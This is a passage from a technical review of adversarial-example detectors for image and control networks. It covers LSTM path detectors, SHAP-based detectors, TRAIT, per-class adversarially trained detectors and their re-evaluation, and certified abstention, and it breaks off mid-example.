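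- forget gate: f_t = sig(W_f e_t + U_f h_t₋₁ + b_f)
- input gate: i_t = sig(W_i e_t + U_i h_t₋₁ + b_i)
- output gate: o_t = sig(W_o e_t + U_o h_t₋₁ + b_o)
- candidate: g_t = tanh(W_g e_t + U_g h_t₋₁ + b_g)
- new memory: c_t = f_t ⊙ c_t₋₁ + i_t ⊙ g_t
- output: h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

From here on, o_t is the output gate. The function sig(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a)) gives values between 0 and 1, tanh gives values between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item. The LSTM learns the matrices W and U and the biases b during training and uses the same values at every step.

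The forget gate controls how much of the old memory survives, and the input gate controls how much of the new candidate enters it. The output gate controls how much of the memory appears in the output. After the last block, one more layer turns the output into the detection score:

p = sig(w · h₁₆ + b)

### A small example

Suppose a target network has four layers and three classes: cat, dog and car. The table gives invented distances for three images. Each cell lists the distances to the three classes in that order.

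| Layer | Clean cat | Cat attacked to become "car" | Clean car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 | 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.3, 1.1, 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2, 1.0, 1.4 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.4 | 1.4, 1.2, 0.2 |

The clean cat image gets steadily closer to the cat reference point. The attacked cat image does the same for three layers, but at layer 4 it is closest to the car reference point. The clean car image is also closest to that point at layer 4, so the earlier layers hold the best evidence of the attack.

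An LSTM with a single unit can use that evidence. Fix its forget and input gates at 1, so that it keeps everything. Let the candidate be tanh(distance to car − distance to cat), which is positive while the image is closer to cat. Let the output gate be sig(5 × (distance to cat − distance to car)), which is near 1 only if the image is now clearly closer to car. Finally, let the detection score be sig(20 · h₄ − 4). After layer 4 the values are:

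| Image | Memory c₄ | Output gate | Output h₄ | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 2.21 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Attacked cat | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| Clean car | −2.21 | 0.998 | −0.97 | 0.00 |

Only the attacked cat combines a positive memory, from layers where it was closer to cat, with an open output gate at the end.

This unit would miss a car attacked to become a cat, which would need a second unit. With 1,000 classes there are 499,500 pairs, far too many for 100 units to handle separately, so the trained LSTM must have learned some more general sign of an attack. Carrara and colleagues do not show what that sign is. They illustrate the late switch with a drawing and leave a quantitative study of the paths to future work, so their detection results support the idea only indirectly.

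### Results on photographs

Carrara and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on attacks and defences, and used 700 for training, 100 for validation and 200 for testing. They attacked each photograph with FGSM, BIM, PGD and MI-FGSM, an iterative method that accumulates gradients over its steps. The perturbation sizes were 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 255. They also used L-BFGS, an older optimization method that searches for a small perturbation and took about a hundred times as much computation as the other attacks.

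They kept only the attacks that changed the target network's label, between 91% and 100% of them, which left 700 clean and 11,758 attacked images for training. They drew training batches in which clean images and the different attacks were evenly represented, so that the detector wouldn't learn mainly the most common attacks. They trained for 100 epochs with Adam.

For comparison, they trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that takes all 16,000 distances at once and has one hidden layer of 100 units. The table gives the AUC for each attack.

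| Detector | Reference points | Closeness | L-BFGS | FGSM | BIM | PGD | MI-FGSM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | medoid | cosine | 0.854 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| LSTM | medoid | Euclidean | 0.743 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.947 |
| MLP | medoid | cosine | 0.551 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.907 |
| MLP | medoid | Euclidean | 0.681 | 0.976 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
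| LSTM | centroid | cosine | 0.709 | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.930 | 0.804 |
| LSTM | centroid | Euclidean | 0.482 | 0.854 | 0.819 | 0.816 | 0.872 | 0.769 |
| MLP | centroid | cosine | 0.388 | 0.694 | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.962 | 0.761 |
| MLP | centroid | Euclidean | 0.626 | 0.820 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.885 |

Over all test images, the best detector had an AUC of 0.988. That figure overstates the detector's performance, because only 200 of the 3,254 attacked test images came from L-BFGS. At the threshold where its false positive and false negative rates were equal, the detector was about 99% accurate on FGSM and related attacks but only about 80% accurate on L-BFGS.

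The four attacks that it detected almost perfectly were also easy ones because their perturbations were large. The smallest, 20 out of 255, is two and a half times the size used to test U-CAN, and the largest is nearly a third of the range from black to white. The detector struggled with L-BFGS, the one attack designed to keep its changes small. L-BFGS changed its most altered pixel by about 20 out of 255 on average, but the result was harder to see.

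Carrara and colleagues conclude that the LSTM performs better than the MLP overall, and they attribute this to its smaller size. The LSTM has about 440,000 weights, which it reuses at every block. The MLP has 1.6 million, so it is more likely to memorize a training set built from only 700 photographs. Their explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. With medoids, the two networks performed almost equally well on the four easier attacks, so nearly all of the LSTM's advantage came from L-BFGS. With centroids, the best detector was an MLP.

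The choice of reference points mattered more than the choice of network. With the cosine measure, switching the LSTM from medoids to centroids lowered its mean AUC from 0.968 to 0.804. Carrara and colleagues don't explain this drop, which is surprising because both are meant to mark the middle of a class. A centroid is an average and may not be close to any real image, while a medoid comes from an actual photograph. It is unclear why this difference would affect detection so much. The gap was far smaller when members of the same group repeated the comparison on faces.

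The experiment also tested the detector only on the five attacks it had trained on, so the results do not show how it would handle an unfamiliar one. None of the attackers knew about the detector, a scenario that Carrara and colleagues call over-optimistic, and they describe their study as preliminary. In *Detecting adversarial inputs by looking in the black box*, an ERCIM News article that cites the study, the group was still planning to test attackers who know about the defence.

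As with U-CAN, there is little reason to expect the detector to withstand an attacker who knows about it, because gradients can pass through the averages, the distances and the LSTM. The attacker would have to control the features at 16 blocks at once, which may require a larger perturbation, but finding out how much larger would take an experiment.

### The same detector on faces

Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, tested the method on a face-recognition network with 16 blocks and a dataset of 500 people. Each image therefore gives 16 × 500 = 8,000 distances. For each person, they picked ten photographs as clean examples and ten others to attack.

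The attacks were BIM, MI-FGSM and the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner. For the first two, ε ranged from 0.03 to 0.3, so the smallest perturbation was less than half the smallest in the 2018 study. They also separated targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong identity, from untargeted ones, which accept any. The best LSTM again used medoids and the cosine measure. The best MLP used the Euclidean distance, with centroids for targeted attacks and medoids for untargeted ones. Their AUC values were:

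| Detector | Goal of the attack | BIM | MI-FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best LSTM | targeted | 0.986 | 0.991 | 0.904 | 0.960 |
| Best MLP | targeted | 0.962 | 0.979 | 0.808 | 0.916 |
| Best LSTM | untargeted | 0.929 | 0.930 | 0.599 | 0.819 |
| Best MLP | untargeted | 0.885 | 0.882 | 0.559 | 0.775 |

The evidence for the LSTM is stronger here than in 2018, because its mean AUC was higher than the MLP's with every combination of reference point and distance. The evidence for medoids is weaker, since replacing them with centroids lowered the LSTM's mean AUC only from 0.960 to 0.948 with the cosine measure and targeted attacks. The large gap in the earlier study may have been specific to that network or dataset.

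The detector did barely better than chance on untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks. Massoli and colleagues suggest that an untargeted attack finds the nearest adversarial image, which leaves a distance-based method little to measure. They also found that images from untargeted attacks lay closer to the centroid of their new class than images from targeted attacks did, so they looked more like ordinary members of that class. The detector therefore has the most trouble with attackers who only want to avoid being recognized.

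Massoli and colleagues also ran the test on unfamiliar attacks that was missing in 2018. Face-recognition systems often use the network to extract features and compare these with stored features of known people, rather than assigning classes. An attack on such a system changes an image until its features resemble another person's. Massoli and colleagues limited the change to 5, 7 or 10 out of 255 per pixel, and about 96% of these attacks succeeded. When the system had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, targeted attacks raised the share of mismatched pairs it accepted from 4% to about 93%.

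They then applied the detectors they had trained on the other attacks. These are the AUC values for the largest of the three limits:

| Detector | Closeness | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Euclidean | 0.972 | 0.700 |
| LSTM | cosine | 0.978 | 0.573 |
| MLP | Euclidean | 0.980 | 0.467 |
| MLP | cosine | 0.915 | 0.609 |

Massoli and colleagues summarize this as an AUC of 98% for targeted and 70% for untargeted attacks, and see it as encouraging for the idea of a "universal" detector. But the two figures come from different detectors, and the one that scored 98% did worse than chance on untargeted attacks. Since a defender has to choose a detector before knowing which kind of attack to expect, the LSTM with Euclidean distances would have been the sensible choice. It scored less than one percentage point below the best detector on targeted attacks and did best on untargeted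 ones.

For targeted attacks, this is good evidence of generalization, because the attacks had a different goal from any in the training set. But an AUC of 0.70 is too low for practical use. Massoli and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the detector.

Simpler detectors use distances without an LSTM, and researchers still use them as baselines. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) compares its method with a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much features normally vary in each direction. The newer method did worse than this baseline in harder cases, such as Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes.

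### LSTMs over feature attributions

The distance path can't be computed without classes to measure distances to. A network that steers a drone or estimates a satellite's position has no classes, because its outputs are continuous numbers. Two related studies at City, University of London, replaced the distances with feature attributions, which measure how much each feature contributed to an output.

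Both use SHAP values, an approximation of the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where F is the set of all features, the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are available. In effect, it averages what the feature adds over every order in which the features could join. Suppose that the output is 0 without any features, 2 with only feature A, 1 with only B and 5 with both. A adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is 3. B adds 1 or 3, so its value is 2, and the two values add up to the full output of 5.

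Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, protected a simulated drone. The drone's network takes depth images and the direction and distance to the goal, and sets the forward speed and the rate of turn. Without a repelling force around known obstacles, the undisturbed drone completed 80% of its flights. BIM attacks on the depth images, lasting five time steps and begun at random moments, cut this to 35%. The paper compares the 35% with 97% for an undisturbed drone, but 80% is the fairer baseline because the 97% was achieved with the repelling force, which was switched off for the attacked flights.

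Hickling and colleagues' detector computes SHAP values for a hidden layer with 48 outputs and gives an LSTM the values from ten successive time steps to detect a sudden change in how the network reaches its decisions. They trained it on 15,000 clean and 15,000 attacked samples and report an accuracy of 90 to 91%. A convolutional detector that used SHAP values for every pixel reached 80%, and a plain fully connected one reached 56%.

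The LSTM was also the only one fast enough to use in flight, taking 0.019 seconds per time step to compute its SHAP values, compared with over 13 seconds for the pixel version. An accuracy of 90% is still low for a drone that makes many decisions in a row. In their procedure, the drone stops whenever the detection score exceeds 0.5. If errors are independent and equally common on clean and attacked inputs, a drone that is not under attack would stop about once every ten time steps.

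Some of the missed attacks may have been harmless. The accuracy includes every attacked input, and in a separate test only about 60% of attacks substantially changed the rate of turn. Hickling and colleagues suggest that an attack with little effect on the decision also changes the SHAP values only slightly.

The second study, *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (Wang, Aouf and colleagues, 2023), concerns a spacecraft approaching a satellite. A network estimates the satellite's position and orientation from a camera image as nine numbers. For each number, the detector computes SHAP values for 1,000 features near the end of the network. The LSTM then processes the nine lists of SHAP values one after another.

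Here each step stands for a different output, so the steps follow neither time nor depth. Wang and colleagues reason that an attack disturbs all nine outputs, so an LSTM may be able to learn dependencies among them. They may be right, but the outputs have no natural order, and Wang and colleagues did not check whether an MLP would have done equally well on the same values.

They trained the detector on FGSM attacks at five sizes, from 0.01 to 0.5, and tested it on the same attack at the same sizes. On simulated flights, its accuracy was at least 99.9% for every size except the smallest, where it was between 96.9% and 99.0%. They also photographed a one-ninth-scale model of the satellite in their laboratory. Although the detector had trained only on computer-generated images, it was 98.4 to 100% accurate on these photographs at the four larger sizes and 90.4% at the smallest.

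Wang and colleagues report averages of 99.21% for the simulation and 96.29% for the laboratory. They do not explain why these are slightly lower than the plain means of their listed results, which are about 99.5% and 97.8%. The averages also include perturbations of up to half the pixel range, which are so large that a trained detector is hardly needed to find them. The 90.4% figure is the most relevant for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, and it comes from a weak one-step attack.

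Neither study tested an attacker who knew about the detector. SHAP values make the decision easier for a person to inspect, but they are computed from the attacked network, so an attacker who changes the input can influence them too.

### TRAIT: a path through training

*From Pixels to Trajectory* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents TRAIT, a detector that also tracks an input through a series of stages, but these stages are epochs of the target network's training. Developers usually discard the versions of a network from each epoch. TRAIT keeps these checkpoints and compares their predictions for the same input.

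The comparison uses a loss. If the correct label were known, attacked and clean images would have clearly different losses over the checkpoints, but a detector in service doesn't have the label. Gao and colleagues therefore use the final network's prediction in its place. At checkpoint k, the value is

L_k(x) = loss( f_k(x), f_K(x) )

where f_k is the output of checkpoint k and f_K is the output of the final network. A small value means that the network already gave nearly its final answer at that stage of training. With 104 epochs, each image yields a list of 103 numbers.

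These lists overlap heavily for clean and attacked images, so TRAIT processes them further:

1. An LSTM autoencoder compresses the list to a few numbers. An autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct its input from a shorter summary, which should keep the main pattern and drop the noise.
2. A Fourier transform converts the summary into the strengths of different frequencies.
3. A deep SVDD, a network trained to map clean inputs into a small sphere, flags whatever falls outside it.

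Carrara's LSTM classifies the image as adversarial or clean, whereas the one in TRAIT only summarizes the path. TRAIT also needs no attacked images for training. Gao and colleagues used about 1,000 clean images and fixed the false positive rate in advance.

On a CIFAR-10 network, at a false positive rate of 1%, TRAIT detected 97.9% of BIM attacks with an ε of 8/255, 98.3% of FGSM attacks and over 99% of Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and JSMA attacks. These rates are much higher than those of the detectors in Carlini and Wagner's re-test, although the two evaluations used different attacks, in both cases ones not designed to evade the detector.

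TRAIT also worked on speech and text, and on networks that predict numbers, such as a person's age. The abstract states that detection exceeded 97% in all scenarios, but several results in the paper are slightly lower. TRAIT detected 95.5% of BIM attacks on a temperature forecast, 96.2% on a larger set of photographs and 95.7% of attacks made with a recent method for speech.

Most detectors struggle with attacks that make the smallest changes, but TRAIT did best on them. It also detected slightly fewer PGD attacks at an ε of 16/255 than at 8/255. This is probably because earlier checkpoints often classify an image differently from the final network when the image is only just across one of the final network's class boundaries. A larger perturbation may fool many checkpoints in the same way and so produce a more consistent path.

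The Fourier transform is harder to explain. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, removing it cut TRAIT's detection rate on BIM from 97.9% to 43.2%. They justify the transform by comparing the losses to a signal that varies over time. The comparison is loose, because they apply the transform after the autoencoder has compressed the losses into numbers that no longer follow the order of training.

Storing about a hundred copies of a network takes a lot of space. With only the first ten checkpoints and the final network, TRAIT still detected 95.9% of FGSM and 95.1% of PGD attacks at the same false positive rate. Ten checkpoints added only about 5% more storage for a language model fine-tuned by training a small set of additional weights. Gao and colleagues put the added delay at 28.5%, but this assumes that all checkpoints run in parallel. Computation still grows with every checkpoint, since each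 input has to pass through all of them.

Gao and colleagues tested TRAIT against an attacker who knew about the detector, which the studies of the other detectors in this section did not do. They gave the attacker every checkpoint and modified FGSM to also keep the image's losses close to those of the clean original. With a strict limit on the difference in losses, only 3.3% of the attacks fooled the target network, compared with 76% under a looser limit. TRAIT detected 95.2% of the successful attacks, at a false positive rate of 2.4%. When the attacker had to train substitute checkpoints, TRAIT detected more than 99%.

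Gao and colleagues call these attacks strong, but FGSM is a weak way to use the large amount of information the attacker had. The attack also tried to preserve the losses of each original image, which is harder than necessary. The losses of any clean image would pass the detector, including those of a real member of the wrong class. A stronger search aimed directly at TRAIT's final decision would be a much better test. Gao and colleagues leave other kinds of aware attack to future work.

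## One adversarially trained detector per class: Yin and colleagues

Metzen's dynamic training used attacks on a detector to improve that detector. Yin, Soheil Kolouri and Gustavo Rohde built a whole defence on this principle and published it at ICLR in 2020. They train a separate detector for each of the target network's classes. The method is called both asymmetrical adversarial training and generative adversarial training (GAT).

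### Why each class has its own detector

Ignoring ordinary mistakes, an image that the target network labels "cat" is either a real cat or something else that an attacker has altered. The cat detector is applied only to images with that label, so it only has to distinguish these two cases.

Gong's detector had to recognize altered images of every class, so it could rely only on the traces that an attack leaves. A detector for the cat class can also use what the image shows. An altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, which is a reason to reject it whatever the attack was.

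Yin and colleagues also argue formally that the defender can maximize the accuracy of the whole system by training each detector separately. This accuracy is the number of correct decisions, added up over the classes, divided by the number of inputs. They justify separate training by saying that the detectors' errors are independent, but it is enough that exactly one detector judges each input.

### The min-max objective

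The output d_k(x) of detector k runs in the opposite direction to the detection scores in earlier sections. A value near 1 means a clean member of class k, and a value near 0 means an altered image of something else. Training looks for the weights θ_k that solve

min over θ_k of { E_out [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(d_k(x + δ), 0) ] + E_in [ L(d_k(x), 1) ] }

E_out is the average over training images from all other classes, and E_in is the average over images of class k. L is the binary cross-entropy defined earlier.

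Suppose the cat detector gives a clean photograph of a dog a score of 0.05, which produces a loss of 0.05. If the worst perturbation within ε raises the score to 0.6, the loss becomes 0.92, and training minimizes this larger value. For a clean photograph of a cat with a score of 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

Yin and colleagues started from a stricter objective, in which the target network also had to classify the perturbed dog image as a cat. They dropped this condition because it made the inner maximum harder to compute. Without it, the maximum is taken over a larger set of perturbations and can't be smaller, so the simpler objective is an upper bound on the original, and the detector trains against an attacker with more freedom than a real one would have. They also sorted the training images by their true labels instead of the target network's predictions, since a network can fit its training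 data almost perfectly.

After these two changes the target network no longer appears in the formula. In principle, a defender could replace it and keep the detectors.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of this size, so training uses PGD to search for it, and PGD may miss the worst perturbation. A badly chosen search can be misleading. In one experiment on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 2/255, a detector trained with coarse PGD steps had an AUC of 0.997 against one attack but only 0.885 against another that used finer steps. A detector trained with finer steps scored about 0.99 against both.

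### Why only one side of the data is perturbed

An attacker benefits when the cat detector accepts a dog. Making the detector reject a real cat doesn't produce a wrong label. The objective for class k therefore uses perturbed images from other classes and clean images from class k.

This makes the task much easier than robust classification. In an extreme case, Yin and colleagues trained a set of MNIST detectors at an L∞ ε of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. At that ε, an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey square. A classifier that must name the digit would be right about one time in ten, no matter how it was trained. But a detector for sevens can reject grey squares, because clean sevens never look like that.

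However, the detectors are not trained on perturbed members of their own class. As with Gong's detector, this may make it easy for someone who only wants legitimate images rejected to succeed. It also matters when the detectors are used to identify the true class of an attacked image.

### Combining the detectors

Yin and colleagues describe two ways to use the set of detectors. In *integrated* detection, the target network classifies the image, and the system flags the image if the detector for that class scores it below a threshold. *Generative* detection does not use the target network. The system labels the image with the class whose detector gives the highest score, and flags the image if that score is below the threshold.

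The table works through three images with invented scores and a threshold of 0.5. In each case the target network answers "cat".

| Image | Cat detector | Dog detector | Integrated | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 0.95 | 0.02 | cat | cat |
| Dog, first attack | 0.10 | 0.80 | flagged | dog |
| Dog, second attack | 0.60 | 0.70 | cat (missed) | dog |

The second attack gets past integrated detection because the unprotected target network has already given the wrong answer. To fool generative detection, the attacker would also have to push the cat score above the dog score. This probably explains why generative detection did better in the experiments when each version faced the attack that worked best against it.

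The word "generative" comes from a probabilistic reading of the scores. If z_k(x) is the logit of detector k, before the function that squeezes it between 0 and 1, then Yin and colleagues treat

p(x | k) = exp(z_k(x)) / Z_k

as the probability density of image x among all images of class k. The constant Z_k makes the density add up to 1 over every possible image, and nobody can compute it. They assume that it is the same for all classes and that all classes are equally common. Bayes' rule then picks the class with the highest logit. Comparing the ten scores is a sensible rule even if the assumption is wrong, but the scores would then not be comparable as probabilities.

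Some evidence suggests that the detectors learn what their classes look like. When Yin and colleagues altered images to raise a detector's score, features of that detector's class became visible, and they could turn random noise into recognizable objects the same way. By contrast, an ordinary adversarially trained classifier gave high scores to unrecognizable images.

### Detection results

On MNIST, each detector was a small convolutional network, trained for 100 epochs on batches containing 32 images of its digit and 32 attacked images of other digits. For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues started from a ResNet classifier with 95% accuracy and fine-tuned a copy for each class. They then attacked each detector directly with PGD. The averages below are computed from their results for the individual detectors.

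| Dataset | ε (L∞) | Mean AUC of the ten detectors | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.980 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.894 | 0.789 |

The cat detector scores lowest on CIFAR-10 at both sizes, which is plausible since the dataset also contains dogs. The main results at 8/255 cover only the aeroplane and car detectors, with AUCs of about 0.92 and 0.95, and the results for the weaker detectors are in an appendix. Yin and colleagues chose the best CIFAR-10 models by their performance on the test images, and say they therefore make no claim about how well the results generalize.

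The first two MNIST detectors in each set kept an AUC of at least 0.96 when the attack used a different distance metric or perturbation size from the one in training. For larger photographs, Yin and colleagues tested only one detector, for the dog class, on a simplified version of ImageNet. Its AUC was around 0.97 at an ε of 0.02, or about 5/255.

They also measured how far an attacker had to move an image to fool generative detection, with the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images. On MNIST the mean L2 distance was 5.65, compared with 3.68 for the best earlier detector, a figure they took from Carlini and Wagner's re-test. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5, compared with 1.1. A distance of 1.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 7 steps out of 255, while the attacks that defeated Metzen's static detector needed about 1 step. They found the distances for generative detection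 with their own search, and a better search might find shorter ones.

### What the method costs

Larger perturbations in training made the detectors worse on clean images. Yin and colleagues measured how well one CIFAR-10 detector separated clean images of its class from clean images of other classes. Training at an ε of 2/255 raised the AUC slightly, from 0.9971 to 0.9981, but training at 8/255 lowered it to 0.9909. At that AUC, the detector scores a random image from another class above a random image from its own class about three times as often as at 0.9971. Training at 8/255 had still not converged after 20,000 iterations.

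The loss in classification accuracy depends on the threshold. Integrated detection can match an ordinary classifier's accuracy on clean images, but only with a loose threshold that lets many more attacks through.

Ten detectors need about ten times the memory of one classifier, and on CIFAR-10 generative classification ran about ten times slower. Yin and colleagues estimate that training takes 2.7 times as long as ordinary adversarial training. That estimate counts only the time spent computing attacks and assumes that all ten detectors train in parallel. It is also based on small batches, and they concede that the comparison would be less favourable with larger ones. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so it would require 1,000 detectors.

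### The 2020 re-evaluation

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested the CIFAR-10 models in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, using an ε of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%. Robust accuracy, the share of test images for which the attacker fails to get a wrong label past the detector, fell from 30% to 11% for integrated detection and from 55% to 37% for generative detection. Both new figures are below what ordinary adversarial training achieves.

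Yin and colleagues added a footnote to their abstract pointing readers to this "thorough evaluation", but they published no corrected figures in the paper. They did soften one claim, from a "performance guarantee" against attackers with a limited perturbation size in the ICLR record's abstract to saying only that the method can withstand such attackers in the later one. The method never had a guarantee in the strict sense, because PGD does not provably find the worst perturbation.

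Even the lower figures are better than those of the early detectors in Carlini and Wagner's re-test, although that re-test set no upper limit on the perturbation, so the success rates aren't directly comparable. Tramèr and colleagues also think a stronger attack is unlikely to reduce the accuracy of Yin's detectors much further. Training a detector against attacks on itself therefore seems to give it some resistance. But on CIFAR-10 the detectors were less resistant than a single adversarially trained classifier, and they take about ten times as much computation to run.

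The case is also a reason to be careful with Metzen's figure of 70% for dynamic training, which came from a simpler test than the one Yin and colleagues used. Yin and colleagues had designed an attack on their own defence, and Tramèr and colleagues found the evaluation good enough that they initially expected the defence to hold. The evaluation still overstated robust accuracy by 18 or 19 percentage points.

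Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the one-sided objective may be part of the problem, because it trains the cat detector to give perturbed dogs a low score but doesn't train the dog detector to keep giving them a high one. They propose perturbing the training images for all the detectors, including the one for the correct class.

### Later detectors trained against themselves

Others have kept training single detectors in this way. In *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023), a detector caught only 50.7% of adversarial examples once the attacker took it into account, but 95.7% after five epochs of training on such examples. But the designers measured this gain themselves, using the same kind of attack as in training, as Yin and colleagues did for their original figures. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) argues more generally for adversarially training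 the detector instead of the classifier.

The most thorough recent test comes from Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*. They replace the set of binary detectors with a single "verifier", a second classifier that starts as a copy of the target network. The target network itself stays fixed. If it labels an image k, the detection score is

A(x) = 1 − g_k(x)

where g_k(x) is the probability that the verifier gives to class k. If the target network answers "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.3, the score is 0.7. The system rejects the image if the score is above a threshold for that class, set so that about 5% of clean images fail.

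For each training image x with true label y, the defender searches for a perturbed copy x′ that fools the target network and also makes the verifier lose confidence in y. The verifier then learns to minimize

CE(g(x), y) + 1.5 · CE(g(x′), y) + 0.5 · KL(f(x) ‖ g(x))

CE is the cross-entropy, with a little label smoothing. KL measures how far the verifier's probabilities on the clean image are from those of the target network f. Here the verifier must assign the perturbed copy to its true class, so it is trained on perturbed members of the correct class, which Yin's detectors were not. One of several terms in the search for x′ also restores the condition, dropped by Yin, that the copy should fool the target network as well.

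Another term in the search uses *activation signatures*. For each class, Vashagh and Razavi-Far select up to 256 values from the target network's late layers that best distinguish real members of the class from attacks aimed at it. This term steers the search towards copies whose values resemble those of a real member. The system needs these signatures only during training.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked the target network and the verifier together on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. The table gives averages over three training runs. "Passed" is the share of attacks that fooled the target network and were then accepted by the verifier.

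| Dataset | Limit on the attack | AUC | Flagged at 1% false positives | Flagged at 5% | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 0.79 | 21.5% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| SVHN | L∞, 8/255 | 0.81 | 24.8% | 41.7% | 56.9% |
| STL-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 0.80 | 29.0% | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 3.0 | 0.65 | 1.4% | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | L2, 3.0 | 0.72 | 1.6% | 2.4% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | L2, 3.0 | 0.88 | 47.2% | 62.0% | 37.6% |

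More than half of the L∞ attacks evaded the verifier on each dataset. It still did substantially better than four simpler detectors, based on confidence or features, under attacks aimed at each detector. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 is below the 0.89 average for Yin's ten detectors at the same ε, but the attacks and test images differ, and the verifier is only one network.

Two other L∞ attacks, which were not used to train the verifier, gave almost the same results. Vashagh and Razavi-Far count this as generalization to unseen attacks. The generalization is mild, since both attacks closely resemble PGD and have the same perturbation limit.

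Yin and colleagues attribute the poor L2 results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN to a failure to generalize across types of perturbation. Perturbation size probably matters too. On a 32-by-32 colour image, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only 1.74, so an L2 limit of 3.0 allows much larger changes than any in the training data. On a 96-by-96 image, the original size in STL-10, the same L∞ limit allows an L2 distance of up to 5.2. If they kept that size, the L2 attack on STL-10 was more tightly limited than the L∞ attack, which would explain why the verifier did best there.

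The verifier classified 85.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.0% for the target network. This loss matters less than it would in ordinary adversarial training, because the target network still supplies the system's labels. The main effect on users is false alarms, which occur on about 5.6% of clean images. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a verifier without the signatures, they found that most of the gain in robustness came from training against attacks on the verifier itself, and the signatures mainly improved its accuracy on clean images.

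## An extra class with a proof of robustness

Every robustness figure so far was measured against particular attacks, and several fell when someone tried a better one. For this reason, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, argue that designers should be able to prove how well a detector performs. They note that detecting attacked images has not been easier in practice than classifying them correctly, and Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, argues that it is not much easier in theory either.

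Their network, like that of Grosse and colleagues, has one extra output, which they call the abstain class. They train the network so that a computer can prove facts about its outputs.

### What a certificate proves

For an image with a known label, a certificate is a proof that the network will either label the image correctly or reject it under any perturbation up to ε. The proof does not depend on how an attacker searches, so it also holds against aware attackers, however much computing time they have. It does not cover perturbations larger than ε or measured with a different distance.

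Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the proof succeeds. If the proof fails for an image, an attack may exist, or the method of proof may be too crude to rule one out. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound. If the proof succeeds for 36% of images and accuracy under the best known attack is 45%, robust accuracy is between 36% and 45%.

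The proof also needs the correct label, so researchers run it on labelled test images. In deployment, the network processes each new image once, and nobody knows whether the certificate would have covered that image.

An earlier kind of certificate works without the true label. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) points out that a provably robust classifier can serve as a detector. Suppose a network provably gives the same label to every image within ε of the one it receives. If someone made that image by altering another by at most ε, the alteration did not change the network's label. A system that rejects every image for which this proof fails will catch all adversarial examples within ε, but it will also reject clean images close to a class boundary. It also has to run the proof on every input.

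### Interval bound propagation

To prove anything about all perturbations up to ε, the defender needs to know how far each logit can move. Computing this exactly is too slow for large networks. Interval bound propagation (IBP) instead computes a lower and an upper bound for every value, layer by layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used IBP to train large networks in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*.

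With an L∞ limit, each pixel starts with the interval from x − ε to x + ε. If the values entering a layer have midpoints m and half-widths r, and the layer has weights W and biases b, then its weighted sums have

midpoints W·m + b and half-widths |W|·r

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. A rectified linear unit then replaces any negative bound with zero. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

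Take two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.4 and an ε of 0.1, so that x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The first layer has two units:

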